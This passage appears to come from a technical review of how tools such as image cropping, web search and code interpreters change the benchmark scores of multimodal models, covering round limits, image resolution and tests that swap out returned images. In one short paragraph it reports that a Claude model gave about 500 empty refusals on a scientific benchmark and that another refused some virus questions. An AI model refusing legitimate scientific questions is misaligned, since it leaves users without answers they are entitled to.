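Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much scores vary by chance. Su and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly and picked one answer per task at random from pools of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. Pool size should not affect the average score, yet the results ranged from 17.1% to 21.1%. This difference is about 8 answers, nearly as large as Claude's tool gap. It would take several runs of each condition to show that the two models depend on different tools.

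The tool-free row also shows that selecting tasks one model fails without tools does not ensure that later models will need tools for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed these tasks without tools, but its successor solved 38 of them that way.

### One toolset, six models

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues gave the same 22 tools to models of very different sizes. The tools can crop and rotate images, draw guide lines, pick out colours, detect edges, run programs and display web pages. The table shows each model's tool gap in points, averaged over four runs, before any training on the paper's own data.

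| Model | Charts | Screen targets | Tables | Visual search | Web pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +3.3 | +6.5 | +5.0 | +18.5 | +2.6 | +7.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +13.4 | +1.7 | +17.2 | +36.0 | +4.2 | +14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +0.2 | +13.5 | +11.5 | −2.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −6.2 | −2.3 | −2.2 | +3.1 | +1.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −1.6 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
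| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.9 | +1.5 | +6.9 | +5.6 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, general models released in 2026, improved the most. The smaller models improved little or got worse, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score on chart questions by only 3.3 points, although each question was selected because tools had raised some model's success rate on it by at least 40 points. Part of the reason may be that some questions one model needs a tool to answer are easy for another, and GPT-5.5 already scored 63.3% on the chart questions without tools. Some questions probably also passed the filter by chance.

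Visual search accounts for about half of the average gain from tools for both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Without tools, they scored only 27.7% and 13.8% on it, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28.3% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.0% on the same questions. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.5 is worse at recognizing visual detail than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025. One possible cause is image size, as in the kayak example. If a provider's service shrinks large photographs, a crop from the original restores detail that a locally run model may have had from the start. The gain from tools would then partly reflect the service's image limit. Running both large models without tools on pre-cut tiles of the original photographs would test this.

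A model's familiarity with the tools may also matter. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points on VisualProbe with a crop tool that its developers had trained it to use. With the larger and less familiar toolset here, it lost 1.6 points on the hard questions from the same benchmark. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a small gap doesn't prove a model cannot benefit from tools.

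### The newest models on scientific questions

*Science Edge Evaluation*, revised in November 2026, has the most recent paired runs. Its questions are about laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images and gels. Its developers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, but they didn't select for questions that need tools, so it is a useful comparison with the tests filtered for tool need.

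Eleven models from 2026 answered the questions with and without tools. Ten had web search and a code interpreter, while Gemini 4 Argon had only search. All eleven scored higher with tools. Gemini 4 Argon had the best score in both conditions, rising from 54.9% to 56.1%. Qwen3.8 Flash improved the most, from 36.6% to 45.5%.

The developers also counted the answers that changed. A language model judged from the records of each changed answer whether a tool had played a real part, and human experts then checked its judgments. The figures in brackets include only the changes in which a tool played a real part.

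| Model | Fixed | Broken | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 127 (103) | 42 (19) | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 101 (84) | 43 (25) | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 132 (75) | 77 (28) | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 113 (101) | 68 (50) | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 (24) | 38 (8) | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 (24) | 74 (15) | +1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64 (48) | 50 (21) | +1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 (4) | 45 (1) | +1.2 |
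| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (42) | 52 (20) | +0.1 |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, together add 327 fixed and 192 broken answers. For some models, these counts use a different tool-free run from the published score, so the net changes may not exactly match the published gaps.

By McNemar's test, the first five models in the table improved significantly with tools and the last four did not. Those four include the three strongest models without tools: Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They still get nearly half of the questions wrong, so they have room to improve. GPT-6 Astra gives the cleanest comparison of the group, because both of its runs used the same interface and requested the maximum reasoning effort. With tools, it corrected 53 answers but got 52 wrong that it had answered correctly without them, a net gain of one.

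These results suggest that general-purpose tools add less on this test as models improve, perhaps because stronger models have already learned the facts that search would find. But the evidence comes from only three models on one benchmark, and one of the three had no code interpreter. GPT-6 Astra could still gain from tools on a task like word search, which is hard for a different reason.

Of Gemini 4 Argon's 103 changed answers, a tool played a real part in only 5. The other 98, about 9% of the test, changed through chance or through differences between the two runs, so they are a rough measure of noise. GPT-6 Astra had a similar number of changed answers, 105, but reviewers judged that tools played a part in 62 of them. Reviewers may have seen a tool as decisive in some cases where the answer would have changed anyway.

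Search again contributed more than image work. Among the fixed answers in which tools played a part, 48% came from finding a fact online, 10% from using search to check an answer, 37% from code that examined the image, and 4% from calculation. The questions draw on published papers, so a search could turn up the answer itself, but the reviewers found only one case of a model obtaining an answer directly and one of a model extracting the source data. The most common problem among the broken answers was poor use of evidence, such as trusting a web page over the experimental result in the question.

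These shares are based on judgements about individual runs, because the ten models that had both search and code were not also tested with only one of them. The shares are weaker evidence than the separate conditions in AgentVista, but they cover many more questions.

### Why vendors' own tools make comparisons unsafe

*Science Edge Evaluation* used the search and code tools that each model's provider supplies. This resembles how customers use the models, but one company's "web search" or "code interpreter" can differ from another's. A model may gain more because it uses search better, or because its provider has a better search engine. Gemini 4 Argon had no code tool, so its gap is not comparable with the others.

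The limits on tool calls and output length also varied. For six of the runs with tools, including those of the two GPT-6 models, the test software left both limits to the provider. It also did not block internet access from the code interpreter, so even a model given only that tool might have retrieved outside information.

The test software compressed image files above a size limit that varied by company: 3.5 mebibytes for Claude, 7 for Gemini, 10 for Qwen and 20 for GPT. A large microscope image could therefore reach one model intact and another compressed. This directly affects comparisons between models, and it also affects the tool gap if one model has more lost detail to recover.

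Another problem is that reasoning effort may have differed between runs, since several providers let customers choose how long a model thinks before it answers. GPT-5.5 has the largest net gain in the table above, but its developers' records don't show whether it used the same effort with and without tools. One file of tool-free answers has 461 correct and another has 477, a difference of 1.4 points. The reviewers' findings suggest that tools did help GPT-5.5, but the size of its gain is less certain than it appears from the counts.

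Safety filters can also change a score, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 500 empty refusals in its tool-free run, nearly half of the test. It was not one of the eleven models with paired runs, but Claude Opus 5 was, and it also refused some questions about viruses. If a provider's filter behaves differently when tools are on, answers will appear fixed or broken for reasons unrelated to the tools. For Claude Opus 5, tools made no real contribution to 56 of the 80 fixed answers.

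Xiang and colleagues gave the six models above the same toolset, which removes the differences between providers' tools. But a shared toolset favours models trained on similar tools, and it may underestimate what a model can do in its own product. The safest comparison is within one model, with the same interface, image files and reasoning effort in both runs. To rank models by how well they use tools, a tester would need to run each model with both the shared toolset and its provider's own.

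## How round limits and token budgets change the score

With the same model, interface and images, the tool gap still depends on how long a run may last and how the scorer treats a run that reaches the limit without an answer. These choices mostly affect the score with tools, because a base run normally ends after one turn.

### Accuracy at a given limit

Suppose a harness allows at most T tool calls per question. Some runs finish within the limit, and the rest are still going when the harness stops them. The score is

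accuracy at limit T = sum, for t from 0 to T, of (share of runs that finish after t calls × their accuracy) + share still running × accuracy of forced answers

If a missing answer counts as wrong, the accuracy of forced answers is zero.

A hypothetical agent finishes 60% of its runs within 4 calls and gets 80% of those right. It finishes another 25% in 5 to 10 calls and gets 60% of those right. It never finishes the remaining 15%. Answers forced by the harness are right half the time. The same model scores 65% under the base protocol.

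| Limit | Unfinished runs | Score with tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calls | Count as wrong | 48% | −17 |
| 4 calls | Forced answer | 68% | +3 |
| 10 calls | Count as wrong | 63% | −2 |
| 10 calls | Forced answer | 70.5% | +5.5 |

At a limit of 4 rounds, 60% of runs finish with 80% accuracy, which contributes 48 points, and forced answers on the other 40% add 20 more. At a limit of 10, another 25% of runs finish with 60% accuracy, which adds 15 points to the 48 and leaves only 15% of runs for forced answers. Whether the tool seems to help or hurt depends on the round limit and the rule for handling unfinished runs.

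The rule also changes how valuable the extra calls look. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 adds 15 points if missing answers count as wrong, but only 2.5 points with forced answers. That is because the 25% of runs that now have time to finish would have been right half the time anyway:

gain from a higher limit = share of runs that finish in the extra calls × (their accuracy − accuracy of forced answers)

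When missing answers count as wrong, raising the limit can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. But if the model must answer when it reaches the limit, a higher limit can lower the score, for instance when the extra calls lead the model away from a good first guess.

All of this assumes that the limit doesn't affect what the agent does before reaching it, so that its first four calls are the same whether it may make 4 or 10. That is reasonable if the harness just cuts the run off, but not if the prompt includes the number of calls left. When the assumption holds, a tester can run the benchmark once with a high limit and work out the score at every lower limit from the logs. If the agent is forced to answer at the limit, the tester also has to return to each unfinished run at the cut-off point and ask for an answer.

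### Unfinished runs in practice

*Neos* (2026) describes an agent that combines web search with cropping and has an explicit forced-answer rule. At turn 50, the last one allowed, the harness disables the tools and instructs the model to give its best-supported answer from the evidence it has collected. Because this instruction comes only at the last turn, it should not affect the earlier turns.

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a very high limit of 100 crops per question. Its 300 questions ask about tiny details in crowded images such as street views and bookshelves. A run counts as wrong if it ends without an answer, exceeds a time limit or keeps producing unusable calls. The crop limit probably has little effect, since even GPT-5.4, which used the tool most, averaged only 11 crops per question.

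A limit of 10 crops would have affected some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash mostly made one to three crops, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 more often made 11 to 20. If missing answers counted as wrong, the lower limit would widen Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 even though neither model's visual ability had changed.

GPT-5.4 might lose much less with forced answers. In 77% of its runs, at least one crop contained the whole target. The first such crop came after 2.2 calls on average in those runs, and the model then made almost 10 more. It still answered only 31% of the questions correctly, so many of the later calls may have achieved little. However, a crop can contain the whole target and still be too wide to read, and the model then needs more calls to enlarge the target.

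The treatment of unfinished runs matters most when many runs use up their budget, as can happen when researchers deliberately corrupt the returned images.

### Mini-o3 beyond its training limit

Mini-o3 is the best-known model whose score rises with the turn limit. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it with at most 6 turns and 32,000 tokens of context per question, then tested it with limits from 4 to 32 turns. Each turn contains either a crop or the final answer, so 6 turns leave room for about five crops.

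Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Unfinished attempts normally get a reward of zero, just like wrong answers. More than 20% of attempts were unfinished at the start of training, so scoring these as zero would have trained the model to answer early, even on questions where a longer search might have succeeded. They therefore left unfinished attempts out of the training update.

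With this change, the model scored 44.4% on the hard set of VisualProbe, with images limited to 1 million pixels, compared with 32.2% for a version trained with the usual penalty. Its correct runs averaged 5.5 turns instead of 3.0. A limit that applies only during training can therefore change how a model behaves under every limit in later tests.

Lai and colleagues report that accuracy on the hard set keeps growing as the test limit rises from 4 to 32 turns. Their breakdown of the correct answers indicates where most of that growth occurs:

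| Turns used | Share of Mini-o3's correct answers | Share without the training change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 53.3% | 69.4% |
| 4 to 7 | 32.4% | 29.5% |
| 8 to 15 | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| 16 to 23 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 24 to 31 | 0.1% | 0% |

Mini-o3's main score on this set is 48.0%. If the breakdown comes from the same runs, the formula gives about 26% at a limit of 3 turns, 41% at 7 and 47% at 15. Mini-o3 benefits from more turns than it had in training, but doubling the limit from 15 to 30 would add only about one point, or one of the set's 106 questions.

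The growth also depends on how the scorer treats unfinished runs. In the loop Lai and colleagues describe, a run ends when it reaches the limit. Forcing the model to answer at that point would probably raise scores at the lowest limits, since the model has already seen several crops by then, and make the curve look flatter.

It is less clear whether the short training limit reduced accuracy. The paper's introduction describes the effect of cutting the limit from 16 turns to 6 as negligible, and the cut shortened training from ten days to about three. But in an appendix comparing 12 turns with 6, the model trained with 12 learns more slowly and reaches a higher score.

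### Which tasks and agents a limit favours

A limit that is ample for one kind of task can make another impossible. The human-written reference solutions in *VisSearch-Bench* have a median of 17 steps. They take at most 5 steps for tasks that involve telling similar-looking objects apart, and up to 61 for tasks that combine several stages of search. A reference step is not always one tool call, but a limit of 10 calls would probably have little effect on the first group and prevent agents from completing most of the other tasks.

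The unequal limits in *InterLV-Search* make its levels hard to compare. Level 2 allows 7 interactions with a fixed collection of images and text, while Level 3 allows 10 on the open web, each with up to three tool calls. GPT-5.4 scores 27.4% on Level 2 and 20.0% on Level 3 without tools, but 38.2% and 44.3% with them, so the harder level appears easier. With tools, the other four proprietary models also score higher on Level 3. *InterLV-Search* attributes this to the larger budget, which gives agents more chances to recover from mistakes. The open web may also offer more routes to an answer.

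The paper also varies the budget within each level. On Level 2, scores plateau at about 5 to 7 interactions. On Level 3, they rise sharply up to 5 interactions, but after that a larger budget sometimes lowers a model's score. Under the formula, this can't happen if runs stay the same and missing answers count as wrong, so the decline must come from forced answers, a change in the agent's behaviour or random variation. The paper's explanation is that extra searches can bring in misleading material. For this to lower the score, the model would have to pass up an answer it would have given under a smaller budget.

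Limits can also differ between agents on the same test. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomGain*, ran four open agents on 1,000 questions about fine detail:

| Agent | Turns | Tool calls | Tokens per turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 11 | 10 | 10,240 | 30.0 |
| Thyme | 5 | 10 | 2,048 | 33.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 11 | 10 | 20,480 | 33.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 11 | 4 | 10,240 | 34.1 |

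Every agent also had a total allowance of 32,768 tokens per question, but Thyme could use less than a third of it, because its five turns of 2,048 tokens add up to 10,240. Pixel Reasoner had the fewest tool calls and the highest score, so a larger allowance didn't guarantee a better result. However, the scores are close enough that the limits could have affected the order. The share of runs that each limit cut off would settle this and is easy to record.

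### Tools when steps are scarce

A tool that does the work of several steps in one call should help most when the agent is allowed few steps. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this, with 361 tasks on a real desktop computer. The baseline agent looks at the screen and uses only the mouse and keyboard. In the other condition, the agent can also call 158 ready-made functions. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four mouse and keyboard steps but only one function call. Forcing the agent to answer doesn't help on a task like this, because a guess can't install the extension.

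Each score below is the average of three runs. Agent-S2.5 combines o3 with a second model that locates things on the screen.

| System | 15 steps: without / with functions | Gain | 50 steps: without / with functions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.4 / 15.8 | +4.4 | 13.9 / 14.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 / 31.3 | +5.9 | 33.8 / 39.1 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 / 20.5 | +13.1 | 13.3 / 27.2 | +13.9 |
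| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 / 20.4 | +12.1 | 12.8 / 25.2 | +12.4 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 / 32.0 | +4.1 | 34.0 / 38.4 | +4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 / 35.3 | +5.1 | 40.1 / 43.3 | +3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 36.7 / 42.1 | +5.4 | 47.1 / 49.5 | +2.4 |

The average gain is 7.2 points at 15 steps and 6.1 at 50, so the functions help slightly more when agents have fewer steps. But the gain is larger at 15 steps for only four of the seven systems, and most of the differences are small. Qwen2.5-VL, Agent-S2.5 and Claude best fit the expected pattern of a larger gain at 15 steps.

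The 50-step limit may still have constrained Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Without the functions, Gemini averaged 40 steps per task and o3 averaged 45, so many of their runs must have come close to the limit or reached it. Claude averaged only 25, so the same limit probably constrained it less.

Extra steps can also make up for missing tools. Claude scored 35.3% with the functions and 15 steps, but 40.1% with 50 steps and no functions. Gemini did better with the functions and 15 steps (20.5%) than with 50 steps and no functions (13.3%). If the run with tools also gets more steps than the baseline, the difference in score therefore reflects both changes.

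### Comparing protocols at equal cost

A run with tools often uses more computation than a direct answer, and the extra computation might raise the score by itself. Counting only the tokens that the model writes misses part of this computation, because each returned image adds tokens to the context and the model has to process a longer context at every turn. The number of written tokens can even fall, as it did when DeepEyesV2 used code on WeMath. A fair comparison needs written tokens, image tokens and running time for both protocols.

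One way to equalise compute is to let the model answer several times without tools and take the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and all its wrong answers are the same. A vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model's chance is only 40%, the vote lowers it to 32%. So voting helps when the right answer is already the model's most likely one, but it can't supply a detail missing from every attempt.

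Voting over repeated answers can't explain some of the gains from tools. On VisualNeedle, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% without tools and 56.0% with them, averaging 3.7 crops per question. Including the final answer, that is about five turns, so a roughly comparable budget without tools would be five direct answers. A correct answer needs at least two of the five votes to win outright, so if each attempt is 16.3% accurate, voting could get at most 41% of the questions right, even with the correct answers spread across the questions in the most favourable way. A real vote would score far lower because the model tends to get the same questions right each time.

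This argument doesn't work for GPT-5.4, which rose from 14.3% to 31.2% with an average of 11 crops. Voting over twelve direct answers could in theory produce that gain, though it seems unlikely. For the gaps of a few points that are typical on V*, voting is a serious alternative explanation, and running the vote is the only way to rule it out.

Another option is to give the base model a larger token allowance. Shen and colleagues let the agents write up to 32,768 tokens in total, while most of the open models that answered directly had 2,048. Two small models with the shorter allowance, ZwZ-8B and Vision-OPD-9B, still scored 47.9 and 46.1, well above all four agents. The agents' low scores therefore can't be due to a smaller total allowance. But the developers of the two small models had trained them to see fine detail in a single view, and had started from newer models than the agents did,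 so the comparison shows little about what the tools contributed.

### Pixels that the base run never received

Input resolution may be the most important thing to equalise when testing a zoom tool, because a crop may only restore detail that the base run lost when the image was shrunk, as in the kayak example. How much the images shrink depends on the benchmark. The table below uses average image sizes reported by Chen and colleagues and two pixel limits that Lai and colleagues tried.

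| Test | Average image | Shrinkage per side at 2 million pixels | At 12 million pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 4.1 million pixels | 1.4 times | None |
| VisualNeedle | 7.5 million | 1.9 times | None |
| VisualProbe, hard set | 20.9 million | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| HR-Bench 8K | 39.4 million | 4.4 times | 1.8 times |

Chen and colleagues downscaled only images larger than 36 million pixels, so their harness sent most VisualNeedle images at full size, though a provider's service may still have shrunk them.

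Lai and colleagues came close to a resolution test when they varied Mini-o3's pixel limit:

| Pixel limit per image | Hard | Medium | Easy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 36.4 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 8.0 |
| 1 million | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 million | 48.0 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 million | 36.1 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 1.0 |

At 12 million pixels, the model averaged one turn, so it answered without cropping. Lai and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model stopped too early. The result is also a rare measurement of how a similar model performs with a sharp picture and no crops. It scored about 46% across the three sets combined, compared with 54% for the cropping version at 2 million pixels and the 33.7% that Wang and colleagues measured for Mini-o3 without tools.

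A sharper first view might recover more than half of the gain from cropping on VisualProbe. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 12-million-pixel version was probably trained separately and may have become better at answering directly. Cropping still added about 12 points on the hard set, where the photographs are slightly shrunk even at the higher limit.

Another control is to give the model the right crop from the start, so that it needs no tool calls. Shen and colleagues did something similar while building their benchmark, keeping a question only if each of two models answered it correctly from a supplied close-up in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One of those models, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 40.5 on the finished benchmark with only the full image. That gap of at least 19.5 points exaggerates the benefit of a close-up, because the researchers selected questions that the models could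 answer from one. The close-up also came with simpler wording and sometimes a red box around the target. A score from a supplied crop is best treated as a ceiling, because the crop removes the need to search as well as adding detail.

A crop can also help by removing distractions, even if it adds no detail. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that processes the full image once, without crops. Partway through the model's layers, the method keeps the image tokens most relevant to the question, adds a compressed summary of the background and drops the rest. With no additional training, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 9.9 points on V*, 4.6 on HR-Bench 4K and 5.5 on HR-Bench 8K. The V* gain is larger than any of the six tool gaps Wang and colleagues measured on that benchmark, although those models started from higher scores.

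The method also averaged slightly higher than DeepScan, a system that searches the image repeatedly, scoring 79.1% against 77.8% over the three tests. It took 97.2% less time than DeepScan on V*. So on these benchmarks, a model can have the detail it needs in its first view and still fail to use it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover detail that the model never received.

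Three additional runs would separate these explanations for a given zoom tool. The first gives the base model the full-resolution image, cut into tiles if necessary. If the base model then matches the agent's score with the zoom tool, the tool was mainly making up for the harness's image limit. The second lets the agent crop only from the shrunken copy, which can remove distractions but can't add detail. If this works as well as cropping from the original, the benefit comes from removing distractions. The third supplies the correct crop without any calls. If the model does well only in this run, its main problem is finding the right place to look.

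## Whether the returned image affects the answer

An agent can crop a photograph, receive the crop and answer correctly even though the crop made no difference. Comparing runs with and without tools can't detect this, but observation replacement can, because it changes only what the tool returns. The agent keeps its prompt and tools and still chooses its own calls, but the harness replaces the real output with something irrelevant, blank or text-only. If the score stays the same, the agent did not need the real output. If the score falls, the reason depends partly on which replacement was used.

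| Replacement | What the model receives | What a fall in the score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Black image or random noise | A picture of the right size with no content | The model needed the crop, or it reacted badly to a tool that looks broken |
| Random crop | Another part of the same photograph | The model needed the region it asked for, or the wrong region misled it |
| Random crop that avoids the target | The same, but never the part with the answer | As above, without lucky hits |
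| Blur or mosaic | The right region without its fine detail | The model needed the detail |
| Fixed line of text | No image | The model needed an image of some kind |

In the kayak example, a random crop would probably contain open water. An agent that ignores its crops would answer as before, while one that checks them would notice the mistake and crop again. The agent that checks could lose far more points, even though its behaviour is more sensible.

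### False crops in six open models

Wang and colleagues replaced every returned crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the photograph. These are their results on V*:

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Change from real crops | Calls per question, real → random | Runs that reached the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
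| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | −2.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | −48.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | −60.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | −64.2 | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |

The pattern is the same on the other four benchmarks. DeepEyes and Thyme stay within 1.6 points of their normal scores, while Mini-o3 loses 50 to 57 points on each.

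Thyme rarely crops images, so its result is weak evidence about whether crops affect the answer. DeepEyes provides better evidence because it crops about once per question. It scores the same with real crops, false crops and no crops.

Pixel Reasoner falls between the two extremes. On VisualProbe it scores 29.7% without tools, 33.7% with random crops and 37.3% with real ones, so about half of its gain doesn't depend on cropping the right region. Its largest fall, 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, may not be real, because it is measured from the suspiciously high score discussed earlier.

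The models also differ in what they write when the returned image is replaced. One V* question asks what a glove is made of. DeepEyes received random noise instead of the crop it had requested, wrote that the glove had a smooth, pliable texture, and answered "rubber". Mini-o3 received a random crop, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and chose another box. Qwen3-VL-8B received a black image, attributed it to a technical problem, and worked from the original photograph.

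When every crop is false, Mini-o3's retries only use up the 12 permitted calls, and a run that passes the limit without an answer counts as wrong. Retrying would be the right response if the model had chosen the wrong region to crop.

To find out how much of the fall came from missing answers, Wang and colleagues repeated the test but forced each model to answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3's score rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 73.0%, and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%. Missing answers therefore account for about 70% of the fall for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3.

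Lost evidence doesn't fully explain the rest of the drop either. Real crops raise Qwen3-VL-8B's score 6.9 points above its score without tools, but replacing them with false crops lowers it by 18.1 points, even with forced answers. That leaves the model about 11 points below its score without tools, so the false crops themselves must have done some harm.

Mini-o3's score falls sharply, to 36.6%. That is about what leading models score on V* when they see only the question, which was 32% to 46% in tests by Chen and colleagues. Mini-o3 still has the whole photograph in its context, but it seems to make almost no use of it after a dozen wrong crops.

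The size of the drop in score also depends on the kind of false image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images, 30.4% with random crops and 28.8% with noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model recognises a black image as a fault but mistakes a plausible crop for the correct image. That explanation fits the scores for black images and crops but not the score for noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. Mini-o3 did worst with black images, at 13.6%. Two more runs with random crops gave Mini-o3 22.5% and 24.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B 36.1% and 28.8%, so chance is not the main reason for these drops.

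### Measuring one crop at a time

Replacing every crop can set off a long chain of retries. Visual Evidence Gain, a measure from the same paper, avoids this by replacing one crop and looking at the model's preference immediately afterwards. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

1. Pause the run just before a call, add the marker that normally opens an answer, and read the probability the model gives to each option.
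2. Subtract the probability of the strongest wrong option from that of the right one. This is the probability gap, which runs from −1 to 1.
3. Let the call go ahead, return the real crop, and measure the gap again.
4. Go back to the same call, return a random crop of the same shape, and measure the gap once more. Wang and colleagues average this over three random crops.
5. Compare the two changes:

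Visual Evidence Gain = (gap after real crop − gap before) − (gap after random crop − gap before)

Suppose that before cropping, the agent gives the kayak a 45% chance of being orange and a 35% chance of being red, a gap of 0.10. After the real crop, the chances are 90% and 5%, a gap of 0.85. After a crop of open water, they are 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.20. The real crop widens the gap by 0.75 and the irrelevant one by 0.10, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.65.

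Making a call can change the model's preference regardless of what the call returns. The text of the call is the same in both branches, so the subtraction cancels its effect.

| Model on V* | Change after real crop | Change after random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with almost no gain or loss | Calls made when already sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
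| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

"Already sure" means the gap in favour of the right answer was above 0.95 before the call, so the crop could add almost nothing.

For DeepEyes, 87% of the change happens even when the crop is irrelevant. Part of this may come from the measurement, because the first reading interrupts the model when it was about to make a tool call, not to answer. Comparing the relevant and irrelevant crops avoids this problem and shows only a small difference.

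Qwen3-VL-8B gives the clearest evidence that returned images can affect the answer. On average, a random crop doesn't change the model's preference, so the gain comes from the real crop helping rather than the random crop hurting. The gain averages 0.55 when the model isn't already sure. Real crops can also mislead the model, and the average is −0.20 in runs that end with a wrong answer.

Mini-o3's later crops help much less than its first. The average gain falls from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 on the fourth and later calls, while the share of crops that clearly push the model away from the right answer rises from 11% to 21%.

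The measure captures an immediate preference, which later reasoning can overturn, and it needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. It is also harder to interpret when answers are free-form. A version for VisualProbe, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct wording, gave medians close to zero for correct runs of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, even though both gain a lot from tools on that benchmark. A few very useful crops could account for those gains without moving the median much.

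### Four groups of runs

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort whole runs into four groups:

- No call: the model answers without using the tool.
- Calling without looking: the model was already sure before its first call, or even its best crop had a gain below 0.01.
- Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the model went on calling after it was sure, or it reached the call limit.
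- Calibrated: at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

The table gives each group's share of the runs on V*, with its contribution to the tool gap, in points, in brackets.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) |
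| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) |

Most of each positive gap comes from the calibrated minority. The paper calls this the illusion of visual tool-use, because a higher overall score suggests that the tool helps generally even though most runs gain nothing from it.

The evidence that the returned image affects the answer is much stronger for Qwen3-VL-8B than for Mini-o3. In Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated runs, accuracy is 36.2 points higher with tools than without, while in its runs of calling without looking, it is practically the same. For Mini-o3, the corresponding improvements are 7.3 and 5.5 points. The 5.5 points probably come from chance or the change of prompt, since a crop that adds no visual evidence can't explain them. The same could be true of much of the 7.3-point improvement.

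Results are similar on HR-Bench 4K. Calibrated runs make up 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's total and contribute 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain. For Mini-o3, they make up 42.8% of the total and contribute 3.4 points of a 4.8-point gain.

The models' reasoning before the first call supports the grouping. It already contains the final answer in about 58% of the runs classed as calling without looking, compared with 28% of calibrated runs.

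### Black crops on VisualNeedle

If small models often don't need their crops on V*, one reason may be that the first view is good enough. Chen and colleagues designed VisualNeedle so that the first view would not be enough. In 297 of its 300 questions, the target covers at most 1% of the image. They tested nine general models from 2025 and 2026 under four conditions: the question alone, the question with the image but no tools, a crop tool that returns black images, and a working crop tool.

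| Model | Question only | Image, no tools | Black crops | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 16.3 | 12.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 36.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 15.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.4 |
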